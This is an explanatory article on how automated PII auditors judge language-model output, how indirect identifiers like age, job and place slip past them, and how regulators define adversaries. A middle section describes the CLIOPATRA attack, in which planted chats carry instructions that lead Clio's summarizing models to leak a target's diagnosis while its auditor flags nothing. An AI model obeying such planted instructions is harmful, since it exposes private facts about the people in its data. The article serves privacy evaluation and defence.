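# Evaluating automated PII auditors on text written by language models: how indirect identifiers are missed and how to measure what remains

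## What a PII auditor checks and what makes text identifying

A PII auditor is an automated check that judges whether a text reveals personally identifiable information (PII), which is data that identifies a person, alone or in combination with other data. Companies and researchers run auditors on text that a language model has produced, such as a summary of customer chats, an answer drawn from a patient's file, or a redacted interview transcript, before anyone else reads it. Auditors are good at catching names, phone numbers and account numbers. They are worse at catching text that identifies someone without naming them, for example by mentioning a combination of age, job and home town that very few people have.

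### Where the auditor sits

The simplest arrangement has one model and one check. For example, Microsoft says that PII detection in its cloud service for language models analyses the text a model returns and filters out any PII.

Anthropic built Clio to study how people use its Claude models without staff reading the conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how a model first summarizes each conversation, under an instruction to leave out private details. Software then groups similar summaries into clusters and drops any cluster with too few accounts or conversations. Next, a model writes a title and summary for each remaining cluster, again under an instruction to leave out private information. Finally, a model acting as the auditor reads the cluster summaries, and Clio removes those that contain private information. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz,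 2026) reports that the auditor rates each summary from 1 (contains direct identifiers such as names) to 5 (contains only general details), and that 3 or higher is acceptable. Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside research groups received only the system's aggregated outputs, after a legal and privacy review.

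An auditor at the end of such a chain receives only the summary, so it must judge from the wording what a reader could infer. Any leak it misses reaches the reader unless a person catches it.

An anonymiser changes the text by deleting, masking or rewording parts of it, whereas an auditor leaves the text alone and reports a finding. Many products do both. The service described in Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)* reports three true-or-false results for PII: whether it detected any, whether it filtered the output, and whether it redacted anything. An operator can set optional checks of this sort to "filter" mode, which returns the finding and blocks the text, or to "annotate" mode, which returns the finding but lets the text through, and so acts only as an auditor.

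Most anonymisers contain some kind of auditor, so tests of anonymisers are also evidence about detection. Presidio, Microsoft's open-source tool, separates detection from replacement. According to Microsoft's *Getting started with text de-identification with Presidio*, the analyzer searches the text and returns a list of findings, each with a type, a start and end position and a confidence score. The anonymizer then replaces the listed stretches of text. It does no searching of its own, so whatever the analyzer misses stays in the output.

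*RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of anonymisation tools, reports that many of the tools failed to detect identifiers that a text only implied, and so made hardly any redactions. *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (Deußer, Sparrenberg and colleagues, 2025) also lists implicit identifiers and context among the weak points of tools that rely on tagging names, places and organisations.

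However, an anonymiser's results are limited evidence of how well an auditor would detect identifiers. Some anonymisers have a language model rewrite the whole text in one step, and if a clue survives, the model may have detected it but blurred it too little. A tool that deletes nearly everything will remove most identifiers without having detected them. Anonymiser results are most informative about detection where the tool left a clue completely unchanged.

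### Direct and indirect identifiers

A direct identifier is a detail that points to one person by itself, such as a full name, a phone number or a social security number. An indirect identifier, such as a person's sex, age, occupation or town, is a detail that many people share but that helps single someone out when combined with other details. A cue is a stretch of text that reveals an indirect identifier, and it can be as short as a pronoun.

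The distinction came from experience with published datasets. According to NIST, the US standards institute, agencies in the 1990s released many files of individual records after removing only the obviously identifying fields. Researchers then found that they could re-identify people by combining the details that remained. These details became known as "quasi-identifiers" or "indirect identifiers". *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000), a study of US census data, used "quasi-identifier" only for the whole combination that picks a person out, but later authors mostly use it for each detail in the combination, which is also its meaning here.

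An invented passage will serve as the running example:

> "She is 47, teaches at the village school, and has had night sweats since March."

It contains no name, number, address or date of birth. An auditor that checks only for direct identifiers would find nothing to flag.

### How the clues add up

Suppose a reader knows, from context or another part of the document, that the woman lives in a district of 20,000 people. The candidate set is the people who fit everything the text reveals. At the start, it contains all 20,000.

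The pronoun "she" narrows the set to about 10,000 women. Roughly 1.3% of people are 47, which leaves 130. If 1 person in 40 is a teacher, about 3 remain. That is an average, and a real district might have one such woman or half a dozen.

The table shows that no single clue comes close to identifying her. The last column gives the size the set would be if an anonymiser removed that clue and left the other two.

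| Clue | Share of people who fit | Candidates from this clue alone | Candidates from the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| "She" | 1 in 2 | 10,000 | 6 or 7 |
| Age 47 | 1.3% | 260 | 250 |
| Teacher | 1 in 40 | 500 | 130 |

The pronoun narrows the field less than the other clues do, but it still halves the set of possible people, however large that set is. Halving a set of 20,000 makes no practical difference, but going from 6 or 7 people to 3 does.

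Identifying information can also be measured in bits, where each bit halves the number of candidates. Cook's *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate* does this for the US population. Picking one person out of 20,000 takes about 14.3 bits. The pronoun supplies 1 bit, the age 6.3 and the job 5.3, totaling 12.6. The other 1.7 bits are the information still needed to pick one person from the 3 remaining candidates.

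All of this multiplication assumes independence: that the share of teachers among 47-year-old women is the same as the share of teachers among everybody. The exact calculation needs conditional shares:

candidates = population × share who are women × share of women who are 47 × share of 47-year-old women who teach

Personal details are usually related, so the independence assumption usually fails. If the 1 in 40 is a share of all residents, the district has 500 teachers. Children and pensioners do not teach, and in many places most teachers are women. If 375 of the 500 are women, and the district has 6,000 women of working age, then 1 in 16 of those women teaches. The candidate set is then about 8 people, more than double the first estimate.

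Multiplying the separate shares can also make a person look safer than they are. Krčo and colleagues point out that a 50-year-old male chief executive is harder to re-identify than a 30-year-old female one. "Woman", "30" and "chief executive" are each fairly ordinary, but the combination is rare. Sweeney gives an example of twelve patients, of whom half are white and five are women. Multiplication predicts two or three white women, but there is only one. Sweeney concluded that one generally cannot predict how rare a combination is from how common its parts are. An auditor that scores each detail separately therefore cannot measure how rare the combination is.

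The estimate also depends on what the reader already knows. To a stranger, "the village school" means some school in the district. A reader who knows which village it is has perhaps ten staff to consider, and only one of them may be a 47-year-old woman. The night sweats barely help a stranger identify her, because no public register records them, but a colleague who has heard her mention them could recognise her from that clause.

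### Re-identification and attribute inference

Re-identification means linking a text or a record to the person it is about. The best-known case began in the 1990s, when a Massachusetts agency that bought health insurance for state employees gave medical data on about 135,000 employees and family members to researchers and sold it to industry, believing it was anonymous. Sweeney (2002), in *k-Anonymity*, recounts buying the Cambridge voter list for twenty dollars and comparing it with the medical data. William Weld, then the state's governor, lived in Cambridge and was in the medical data. On the voter list, the candidate set shrank from six people with Weld's date of birth to the three who were men, and then to the one who lived in his ZIP code (the US postal code).

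An adversary does not always need to narrow the candidates to one person. Anthropic's test for its released summaries (*Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”*, 2026) counts an attack as successful if it reaches a small enough set of real, identifiable candidates, with the acceptable size depending on how sensitive the finding is. Legal tests use different criteria. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), still a consultation draft, base theirs on whether someone could distinguish the person from others in a given context.

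Attribute inference is working out a fact about a person that the text does not state. Many readers would guess from the woman's night sweats at 47 that she is going through the menopause, though the passage never mentions it. Such inferences can do harm with or without re-identification. A neighbour who already knows that the passage is about her may still learn something about her health. An auditor therefore has to look for both clues to who the person is and clues to facts about the person, and the same words can be both.

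### The census figures and k-anonymity

Sweeney's 2000 study used summary tables from the 1990 US census to estimate that 87% of the population (216 million of 248 million people) likely had a unique combination of five-digit ZIP code, sex and full date of birth. The figure fell to 53% when town or city replaced ZIP code, and to 18% when county did.

A rough count makes the result plausible. In *Simulating identification by zip code, sex, and birthdate*, Cook (2018) assumes a life expectancy of 78 years, which gives 56,940 combinations of birth date and sex, and compares that with the about 9,330 people in an average ZIP code. Because there are six times as many combinations as people, most people will be the only one in their ZIP code with their birth date and sex.

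Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated Sweeney's calculation and got 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000, rather than 87%. Sweeney's paper gave too little detail about the method for Golle to explain the gap for certain, but Golle suspected the source data. The full 1990 census tables could not be searched by ZIP code, and the sample tables that could be searched this way grouped ages into five-year bands. People still quote the 87%, but Golle's figures are safer to use because that paper sets out its data and formula in full. Both results are estimates from population counts, not from attempts to find actual people.

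The running passage gives an age but no birthday, so Golle's figures for year of birth apply more directly to it. With only the year of birth instead of the full date, the share of people who were unique on sex, ZIP code and birth fell from 63% to 0.2%. The typical person under 50 shared those three facts with a group of about 200, which is the same order of magnitude as the 130 women left after "she" and "47" in the example. Demographics this coarse hide people reasonably well until a further detail, such as a job, narrows the group, and free text contains many such details.

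Sweeney's solution for tables of records was k-anonymity. A table satisfies it if every combination of indirect identifiers that occurs in the table occurs in at least k rows, so that nobody can match a person to fewer than k records. The data holder achieves this by coarsening or removing values. In Sweeney's worked example, with k = 2, full birth dates become years, ZIP codes lose their last digit, and each of the eleven rows then has the same race, birth year, sex and area as at least one other row. But k-anonymity does not hide a sensitive value that all the matching rows share. Two rows in the example describe Black women born in 1965 in the same area, and both list hypertension, so anyone who knows that such a woman is in the table learns her diagnosis without knowing which row is hers.

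k-anonymity does not carry over neatly to prose. A passage about one woman is in effect a table with a single row, so the count that matters is the number of people in the outside world who fit it. Sweeney has a separate name for that version, k-map, and notes that a data holder can find it extremely difficult to check. The method also assumes that the holder can list in advance which columns could serve as indirect identifiers. In a table that is a fair assumption. In free text any phrase might be one, and Tamkin and colleagues give the richness of Clio's written descriptions as the reason they could not easily apply k-anonymity or similar formal guarantees.

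The idea of a minimum number of candidates still applies. Krčo and colleagues treat a person as re-identified when the chance of a correct match is above 0.2, which corresponds to fewer than five candidates. The running example fails by that rule with 3 candidates, but would pass with the corrected estimate of 8.

### Sensitivity and false positive rate

Two rates describe how well an auditor performs. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of real leaks that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags. Suppose 100 of 1,000 summaries leak something, and an auditor flags 60 of those and 45 of the 900 harmless ones. Its sensitivity is 60% and its false positive rate is 5%. The operator sees 105 flags, nearly half of them false alarms, and releases the other 895 summaries, 40 of which leak. The two rates need to be read together, since an auditor that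 flagged everything would have 100% sensitivity but also a 100% false positive rate.

Many tests score a tool by the share of identifiers it finds, counting each one equally. Krčo and colleagues object that a tool can score well on this measure by catching low-risk details such as sex while missing high-risk ones such as dates of birth. In the running passage, a tool that catches any one of the three narrowing clues scores one third. Yet 130 women still fit the text if the tool removes the job, compared with 6 or 7 people if it removes the pronoun.

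## Defining the adversary and the outcomes that count as leaks

To compute an auditor's sensitivity, an evaluator must first sort the test texts into leaks and harmless texts, and that sorting depends on who might read them. A stranger could not be sure who the teacher in the running passage is, but a colleague might recognise her. Whether an auditor is wrong to clear the passage therefore depends on which reader the operator wants to guard against.

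The choice of adversary can change an auditor's scores a great deal. In the earlier batch of 1,000 summaries, 100 leaked something, and the auditor flagged 60 of those plus 45 harmless ones. Suppose those labels assumed the reader was a stranger, and an evaluator relabels the batch assuming the reader is a colleague. The evaluator finds 200 more leaks, 40 of them among the 45 supposed false alarms. The auditor's flags are unchanged, but its sensitivity drops from 60% to 33% (100 of 300) and its false positive rate from 5% to 0.7% (5 of 700).

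A threat model fixes the labels in advance by defining who the adversary is, what they know and can do, and which outcomes count as harm. Regulators have published several tests that can serve as a starting point, though the tests differ a lot in how much outside knowledge they allow the adversary.

### Recital 26 and the EDPB's criteria

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data but not to anonymous data. Under Recital 26, part of its explanatory preamble, a person is identifiable if the organisation holding the data, or anyone else, could identify them by "means reasonably likely to be used". Whether a means is reasonably likely to be used depends on factors including cost, time and the available technology.

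The EDPB explains this test in the draft guidelines it adopted for consultation in July 2026. The chance of identification must be insignificant in practice, but it need not be zero. An organisation can disregard a method of identification that is impossible, that would take disproportionate effort, or that the law effectively forbids. A ban in a contract does not count as a legal ban.

The same text can be anonymous for one reader and personal data for another. The EDPB cites a case in which the EU's top court assessed a press release from the perspective of investigative journalists, because press releases go to them. If a business partner could easily hire someone to re-identify people, that method counts even if the partner lacks the skills to do it.

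The EDPB's list of possible adversaries includes rogue employees, friends, colleagues, neighbours, journalists, cybercriminals and intelligence agencies, though an organisation need not consider all of them in every case. The board cautions against ruling anyone out for "lack of motivation", since motives are hard to prove and can change, and people sometimes identify others by accident. It also expects AI, especially AI agents, to reduce the time and cost of re-identification. A text that was anonymous when an evaluator labelled it may therefore not stay anonymous.

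For the technical assessment, the draft sets three criteria:

- Record isolation: the data must not contain a combination of attributes that is unique to one person. Freshfields, a law firm, relays the board's example of an office where many people work in finance and many leave after 8 p.m., but perhaps only one does both.
- Linkage: nobody should be able to match a record to one in another dataset that certainly or very probably concerns the same person, as Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* summarises it.
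- Inference: the data must not support a "specific and meaningful" conclusion about an individual. A conclusion is specific if it concerns one identifiable person. It is meaningful if it could affect that person's rights and interests, relies on the data in question, and could not have come from general knowledge.

The EDPB illustrates the inference criterion with the statement that green is a popular colour. Someone might guess from this that Connor likes green, but the guess rests on a fact about people in general, so the statement remains anonymous. Similarly, a guess that a woman of 47 is going through the menopause would not count if it rested on her age and sex alone. It would count if it used information about her, such as her night sweats, and the reader could identify her. When the reasoning is hard to trace, the EDPB suggests attempting the inference on data produced with the person's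 record and again on data produced without it. An inference that works only with the record depends on that person's data.

Summaries of groups can also reveal information about individuals. In another of the board's examples, a manager learns that every member of the team answered a survey and that nobody rated the company culture above 3 out of 5, so the manager knows that each of them is critical of it.

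Data that meets all three criteria is anonymous, while data that fails any of them needs further analysis. Like k-anonymity, the record-isolation test is of little use for a lone passage, so the analysis has to consider people outside the data. The board also permits a simplified approach, which ignores differences in what readers know and can do. This can class harmless data as personal, but it would give an evaluator one cautious set of labels instead of a set for each kind of reader.

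### The motivated intruder

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes a more specific adversary. Its *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* tells organisations to imagine a "motivated intruder" who is reasonably competent, can use the internet, libraries and public documents, and asks people who may know more. Examples include journalists, estranged partners and stalkers. For financial records and other high-value data, organisations should also consider intruders with stronger skills and tools.

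The ICO lists generative AI chatbots among the obvious sources for an intruder, alongside church records and genealogy websites. It does not specify a level of capability or a budget, so an evaluator has to choose both, and a text that passes the evaluation may still leak to an intruder with a stronger model.

The ICO does not treat a lucky guess as a disclosure. The intruder needs some certainty that the information is about one person and not another. Similarly, in an EDPB example, an entity estimates the salaries of everyone in an organisation and is confident that one estimate is right, but cannot tell whose it is. This method fails to identify anyone, while one that reliably identifies a single person in a large dataset succeeds. An attack that is right 20% of the time is therefore much more serious if the attacker can tell which answers are right.

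The ICO is reviewing this guidance because of a 2025 change in the law. It has also drafted separate guidance for research, and its *Consultation on draft guidance about anonymisation, pseudonymisation and research* (2026) ran from August to October. According to Leiu's *ICO consults on draft guidance on anonymisation and pseudonymisation for research* (2026), the ICO warns in the draft that a text's content may identify someone even after an organisation has removed the direct identifiers.

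### HIPAA's list and its alternative

US health privacy rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) provide two ways to de-identify data, which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) calls Safe Harbor and Expert Determination.

Under Safe Harbor, an organisation removes 18 types of identifier that belong to the patient or the patient's relatives, employers or household members. Most are direct identifiers, such as names, phone numbers, medical record numbers and full-face photographs. The list also covers places smaller than a state (except the first three digits of most ZIP codes), parts of dates other than the year, and ages over 89.

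In the running passage, "she", "47" and "teaches at the village school" could all stay, because the list does not cover sex, ages under 90 or ordinary jobs, and the passage does not name the village. On a plain reading, only "since March" would have to be removed, because the month a symptom began is part of a date about the patient. A check built on the list would miss the three details that together narrow the patient to a handful of people, and would flag one that hardly helps a stranger identify her.

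Safe Harbor has two conditions that go beyond a fixed list. The eighteenth type of identifier is any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code, and HHS gives the job description "current President of State University" as an example. The organisation must also have no "actual knowledge" that the remaining information could identify someone. In one HHS example, removing the listed identifiers would not be enough because a patient had given birth to an unusually large number of babies at once and the organisation knew the press had covered it. The knowledge must be clear and direct, and having read studies of re-identification does not count. These rules apply equally to free text.

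Under Expert Determination, a qualified person must conclude, and document, that there is only a "very small" risk that an anticipated recipient could identify someone by combining the data with other reasonably available information. HHS sets no numerical threshold. Experts consider whether a detail stays the same over time, whether it appears in sources that also give names, and how well it distinguishes the person. A blood glucose reading carries low risk because it varies and rarely appears with a name outside healthcare, while a date of birth carries high risk. Risk also depends on the price of outside data. HHS notes that the voter register was free in North Carolina but cost over $15,000 in Wisconsin, so the same records could be riskier in North Carolina.

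| Standard | Adversary | What a list-based check could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Recital 26 and the EDPB's criteria | Anyone with means reasonably likely to be used | Obvious failures, such as a name |
| ICO's motivated intruder | A competent person with public sources, enquiries and AI tools | Obvious failures |
| HIPAA Safe Harbor | None specified for the listed types | Removal of the specific types, but not the catch-all or the actual-knowledge condition |
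| HIPAA Expert Determination | An anticipated recipient with reasonably available information | Obvious failures |

Safe Harbor is the only standard that a list-based check could come close to satisfying. Under the others, a text fails if it contains a name, but it can also fail when the check finds nothing on its list.

### The threat model for Anthropic Insights

Anthropic published a full threat model in August 2026 for the data it releases from Anthropic Insights, the system formerly called Clio. Anthropic assesses each release against the EDPB's three criteria and bases its adversary on the ICO's motivated intruder, adding the assumption that this person has the most capable AI models available. It counts four outcomes as harms:

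- Identity linkage: connecting an identifiable person to their use of Claude or to something they discussed with it, such as a bankruptcy.
- Attribute disclosure: learning a sensitive, non-public fact about an identifiable person, even if the data never states it.
- Small-group disclosure: attributing a fact to the members of a small, identifiable group, such as one local congregation.
- Organisational disclosure: linking an identifiable organisation to a non-public activity, such as an unannounced product. Anthropic regards this as a matter of commercial confidentiality, but includes it.

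The adversary has all the published clusters and knows the method, including the study's questions, the sample size and prompts much like the real ones. They can also use anything a member of the public could reasonably obtain, such as news archives, social media, public records and other chat datasets, and will spend some money on computing.

A colleague's memory of the night sweats seems to fall outside that limit, but the EDPB lists colleagues as possible adversaries, and the ICO's intruder can question people who know the target. Excluding what colleagues know would matter a great deal for an auditor that checks case notes about one person. It matters less for a summary of many users' conversations, because a colleague would find little to recognise in it.

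Anthropic does not count patterns in large groups, such as some Claude users job hunting, as privacy harms. Nor does it count findings that merely look bad for Claude. Working out a count that the system has suppressed is a harm only if it leads to one of the four outcomes. For example, if a cluster of 100 conversations is 70% "low" frustration and 29% "medium", the remaining conversation must be "high", but that alone does not reveal who the user was. The threat model also excludes Anthropic's internal use of the system and the security of its servers.

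Anthropic considers it much worse to narrow a cluster about ending a relationship to twenty real people than to narrow a cluster about swimming to the same number, because the acceptable number of candidates depends on how sensitive the finding is. An evaluator who adopted this rule would have to set a threshold for each topic before labelling any texts.

### The Imperial College audit and the manual review

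Before the release, Anthropic gave the threat model and the clusters it was about to publish to a team at the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London. The team had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, with more available, to try to re-identify users or cause any of the other harms. Anthropic reports that the team did neither. It has since updated the threat model, so the published version differs from the one the team used.

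The team linked one cluster to a popular open source project with high confidence, because the cluster's description kept distinctive wording from the software. Anthropic did not count this as a violation, since the team could not connect the project's use to any identifiable person, small group or organisation. It still plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster, make descriptions less likely to repeat distinctive phrases, and run the team's linking method on future releases.

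The result is evidence that these particular clusters resist attack by a capable outsider with a modest budget. It is much weaker evidence of how well the automated auditor works, because the team attacked text that had already passed through summarisation, minimum cluster size thresholds, the auditor and a human check.

In that human check, Anthropic's staff reviewed every cluster before sharing the results with three research groups. They redacted or removed 1.9% of the open-ended clusters for Stanford, 3.33% for Oxford and 1.8% for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Staff were also checking for quality and safety problems, and they redacted descriptions of how users had got around Claude's safeguards, so these figures do not measure the share of leaks that the auditor missed. The Oxford figure excludes a whole set of clusters that Anthropic dropped because it suspected a badly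 worded prompt had made them misleading.

The true leak rate could be lower than these figures, because some removals had nothing to do with privacy, or higher, because the reviewers may have missed leaks. To estimate it, Anthropic would need a count of the removals made for privacy reasons and an estimate of the leaks the reviewers missed.

### The dispute over planted conversations

The Imperial team worked only from published material. Annamalai and colleagues argue that this left out an important adversary, someone who plants conversations in the system. In their CLIOPATRA attack, a person who already knows a few facts about a target submits invented chats that resemble the target's. These chats contain instructions meant to make the summarizing models include the target's private details in the published output.

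The test of the attack used a local copy of Clio and 100 invented medical chats as targets. Each target went into a sample of 1,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats. The adversary knew the target's age, gender and one symptom. When Claude models ran the pipeline, the strongest version of the attack named the right disease for 39% of targets. A language model that guessed from the same known facts, without seeing any summaries, was right for 22%.

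A more cautious version answered only when it found a matching summary that mentioned a disease. It answered for 17% of targets and was right every time. This is the more worrying result under the EDPB's and ICO's approach to certainty, because the adversary knows which answers to trust. In a separate test, Clio's own auditor flagged none of the summaries that revealed a disease.

The attack weakened as the dataset grew. With five known symptoms, the cautious version gave an answer for 26% of targets among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. Its answers were still all correct at the largest size, but two answers from 100 targets are weak evidence of perfect precision. Annamalai and colleagues consider even a handful of exposed users a serious breach, and the EDPB's draft partly supports them, since under it a method can succeed by identifying one person. Each study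 in Anthropic's pilot used about 250,000 conversations, more than the largest dataset in these tests.

In its threat model, Anthropic describes planting conversations as possible but so difficult that the effort is far out of proportion to the reward. Anthropic publishes the sampling window only after a study, so an outsider would not know when to plant the chats or what question the researchers were asking. The chats would then have to be randomly sampled, cluster together, and get past both automated and human review.

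Random sampling is probably the biggest obstacle for an adversary who plants chats. If a study drew 250,000 conversations from 100 million, its sample would include, on average, only 1 in 400 of the planted chats. The target's conversation would also have a 1 in 400 chance of selection, and planting more chats would not improve that.

Annamalai and colleagues reply that the pilot makes the attack easier and more tempting, because outside researchers, or people they know, could learn about a study in advance. They argue that Clio's privacy now depends mainly on the difficulty of inserting many conversations, potentially millions. They doubt that this is much of a barrier, and cite Anthropic's own September 2026 report on misuse as evidence that malicious actors routinely do it. Anthropic considers malicious researchers separately, and points out that outside researchers never run queries themselves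 and that its staff review each study's design. Those safeguards don't address a researcher who tells somebody else about a study, although advance knowledge would not get the target's conversation into the sample.

Before the Imperial audit, privacy consultant Damien Desfontaines criticised the original Clio paper in *Research highlight* for overlooking planted data. He argued that developers of "privacy-preserving" systems should have to state their assumptions about attackers, as designers of cryptographic protocols do. He also conceded that Clio might not need formal privacy guarantees in practice, partly because Anthropic was not sharing the data publicly. Anthropic's August release of the pilot's clusters weakened that reason, but his others, such as sampling, still apply.

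Neither side has measured how often planting would work on the live system. The CLIOPATRA experiments show that planting works on a copy of the system, with invented targets and far fewer conversations than Claude receives. Anthropic argues that the attack faces practical obstacles. The Imperial team failed to re-identify anyone, but they did not plant anything, so their result doesn't show whether planting would work. Anthropic could measure this by planting invented conversations from its own test accounts during a real sampling window and counting how many of the planted details surfaced.

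## How pattern-based and model-based auditors reach a verdict

A threat model defines which texts an auditor should flag, but the texts it actually flags depend on how the auditor works. A pattern-based auditor uses written rules or a trained tagger to mark stretches of text that belong to listed types, such as names or card numbers. A model-based auditor is a language model prompted to judge, score or list the private information in a text.

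### Rules, checksums and confidence scores

Presidio is a typical pattern-based tool. It mainly targets direct identifiers, because it searches for "entities", which Microsoft defines as stretches of text that can "directly identify an individual".

Presidio runs a set of recognisers over the text, each of which looks for one or more types of PII. The simplest kind uses a regular expression, which is a pattern of characters. In one Microsoft example, a rule treats any run of digits as PII. On the sentence "I live in 510 Broad st.", it returns the type NUMBER, the start and end positions 10 and 13, and a score of 0.5. The rule's author sets that score in advance, so a house number and a passport number would get the same score.

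Loose patterns cause false alarms. Microsoft notes that a driver's licence number could be any nine-digit number. One remedy is a checksum, which works when some digits can be calculated from the others. The last digit of a payment card number can be, so about nine in ten random strings of the right length fail the test. Presidio also checks nearby words, and raises a match's score if a word such as "licence" appears near the number. Microsoft's *PII entities supported by Presidio* lists a pattern and a checksum for card numbers, and a pattern and context words for US driver's licences.

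Names and places have no fixed format, so Presidio finds them with a named-entity tagger, a model trained on labelled sentences to mark people, places and other named things. According to Microsoft's *Presidio Analyzer*, the tool loads a tagger from the spaCy software library by default, and operators can add others.

Presidio then drops any finding that scores below a threshold. Microsoft sets the default at 0, so Presidio keeps every finding until an operator raises the threshold. Presidio gives no verdict on the text as a whole, so the operator has to supply a rule. The obvious rule is to flag any text with at least one finding.

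The standard types include names, phone numbers, email addresses, places, dates and official numbers from eleven countries. One type covers the indirect identifiers nationality, religion and political group, but none covers gender, occupation, family relationships or symptoms.

### Trained taggers

Some newer tools rely on a trained tagger for every type. GLiNER is a family of small models that take a text and a list of types and return the matching stretches of text, each with a score. *RedactionBench* (2026), a benchmark for redaction tools, lists the 42 types for one such tagger, made by the company Gretel. They include passwords, licence plates, cities and dates, but none covers gender, jobs, family or symptoms. The successor described in NVIDIA's *gliner-pii* (2026) has more than 55 types, and NVIDIA tested it with a score threshold of 0.3.

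A GLiNER model takes its list of entity types as text input, so an operator can add "occupation" without retraining it. How well it finds occupations depends on its training data. Zaratiana, Lewis and Hurn-Maloney (2026) trained the 42-type model in *GLiNER2-PII* on 4,910 synthetic texts, partly because real personal data is hard to collect and share.

OpenAI's Privacy Filter, released in April 2026, has a fixed list of eight types: names of private people, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. The model card from OpenAI (2026) describes how it works:

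1. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
2. In a single pass, it gives each token a probability for each of 33 labels. One label means "not private". The other 32 are four for each type, and record whether the token begins, continues, ends or is the whole of a private stretch.
3. A decoding step chooses the most probable sequence of labels that makes sense, so that no stretch can end before it has begun. Operators can adjust this step to mark more text or less.

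Privacy Filter uses the words on both sides of a token, but it depends heavily on clues close by. In OpenAI's tests on simple items such as a landline number, the model found 86% of the items when words identifying the type came just before, 71% when they came just after, and 58% when there were none. In a harder test, a text first explained that "marigold" would stand for an electricity account number and gave the number much later. The model missed the number more often the further it was from the explanation.

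The model is also trained to leave some clues unmarked. OpenAI says its training policy often preserves context that is "not strongly person-linked", and an operator who wants a different policy has to label examples and train the model further on them. A modest number of examples can be enough. On a set of synthetic legal and medical questions, training on a tenth of the available examples raised F1, a score that accounts for both missed and wrongly marked tokens, from 0.545 to 0.962.

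Microsoft and OpenAI both warn against treating a clean result as proof of anonymity. Microsoft says there is "no guarantee" that Presidio will find everything sensitive, and OpenAI says Privacy Filter is "not an anonymization tool".

### Prompts and rubrics

A model-based auditor gets its definition of PII from a prompt, which an operator can change in minutes. *PII purifier*, from Anthropic's prompt library, is a short example. It instructs the model to replace all personally identifying information with "XXX", especially names, phone numbers, and home and email addresses. The prompt also covers PII disguised with extra spaces or line breaks. If the text contains no PII, the model should copy it word for word.

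This prompt produces redacted text, but an operator can use it as an auditor by comparing the output with the original. Replaced words count as findings, and an unchanged text passes. Other prompts have the model list private items with their types, or answer yes or no.

Clio's auditor gives the score from 1 to 5 mentioned earlier. In the prompt that Tamkin and colleagues published, the model rates the title and description of a cluster on these levels:

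| Rating | Meaning in the prompt | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contains "names, locations, proper nouns", or could identify one person or a few | Removed |
| 2 | Could identify "specific companies, websites, communities, schools" | Removed |
| 3 | Could narrow the field to "the order of a few thousand people" | Kept |
| 4 | Mostly general, but could identify someone "given the right context" | Kept |
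| 5 | Contains "only general information" | Kept |

The prompt adds twelve rated examples and five questions to consider, such as whether the text mentions events or circumstances that someone could trace to an individual. The model must write a justification before it gives its rating.

The scale has a large gap between levels 1 and 3. A description that fits 200 people matches neither "a small number of individuals" nor "a few thousand", and level 2 covers it only if it points to a particular organisation or community. Otherwise, the model has to round to level 1 or level 3.

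### The teacher's passage in each auditor

The table shows what each auditor would probably do with the running passage about the 47-year-old teacher who has had night sweats since March. These illustrative results are based on the published types and prompts, and a real run could differ.

| Auditor | Probable finding | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio with its standard types | "since March" | It has a type for dates, but none for the other clues |
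| GLiNER tagger with Gretel's types | "March" | It also has a type for dates |
| Privacy Filter | Nothing | Its date type covers only dates that identify a private person |
| PII purifier prompt | Nothing | The passage has no name, phone number or address |
| Clio's rubric | A rating from 1 to 4 | The rating depends on what the model assumes about the reader |

Presidio and the GLiNER tagger would flag the passage for the wrong reason, because the month they detect barely helps a stranger identify the woman. An evaluator who checked only whether the auditor flagged the text would count this as a success.

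Clio's rubric could support any rating from 1 to 4. If the model rates the passage against the population of a small district, it fits a handful of people, which supports a 1. The mention of an unnamed school might justify a 2. If the model uses a whole country instead, thousands of women fit, which supports a 3. A 4 is also reasonable, because the reader would need to know the district. A rating of 1 or 2 would remove the passage, while a 3 or 4 would keep it.

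Anthropic wrote Clio's rubric for descriptions of many users' conversations, where a passage about one woman should be rare. But an operator who used it to check case notes would run into this problem constantly.

### Why indirect identifiers get through

The simplest reason an auditor misses an indirect identifier is that it lacks a type for it. A tagger with no label for jobs cannot mark "teaches at the village school", however well it processes the sentence. An operator can add types, but false alarms soon become a problem. A recogniser for "she" and "he" would mark something in nearly every text about a person. If one finding is enough to flag a text, the operator will probably turn that recogniser off again.

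That happens because pattern-based auditors check each stretch of text separately. "She" matters in the running passage only because the age and the job have already reduced the number of people it could describe. Confidence scores don't help, because they measure how likely a stretch is to belong to its assigned type. A tagger can give "John Smith" a very high score as a name, though thousands of people share it. To catch the teacher, an operator would need an extra rule for combinations, such as flagging any text that gives an age, a job and a small place. Even that rule would treat a teacher and a lighthouse keeper alike, because it doesn't account for how rare a job is.

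A language model reads the whole passage at once, so it can in principle notice when details together identify someone. Whether it looks for such combinations depends partly on the prompt. The PII purifier's examples are all direct identifiers. Clio's definitions are much broader, since level 1 includes anything that could identify a small number of people, but its examples are not much broader. Six of the twelve are rated 1 or 2, and all six contain a proper noun, such as a person's name or the name of a boba shop. The example closest to the teacher, a "second-year B.Tech CS student" who wants to do better in their studies, is rated 4, so a model that follows the examples will learn to treat descriptions of unnamed people as safe.

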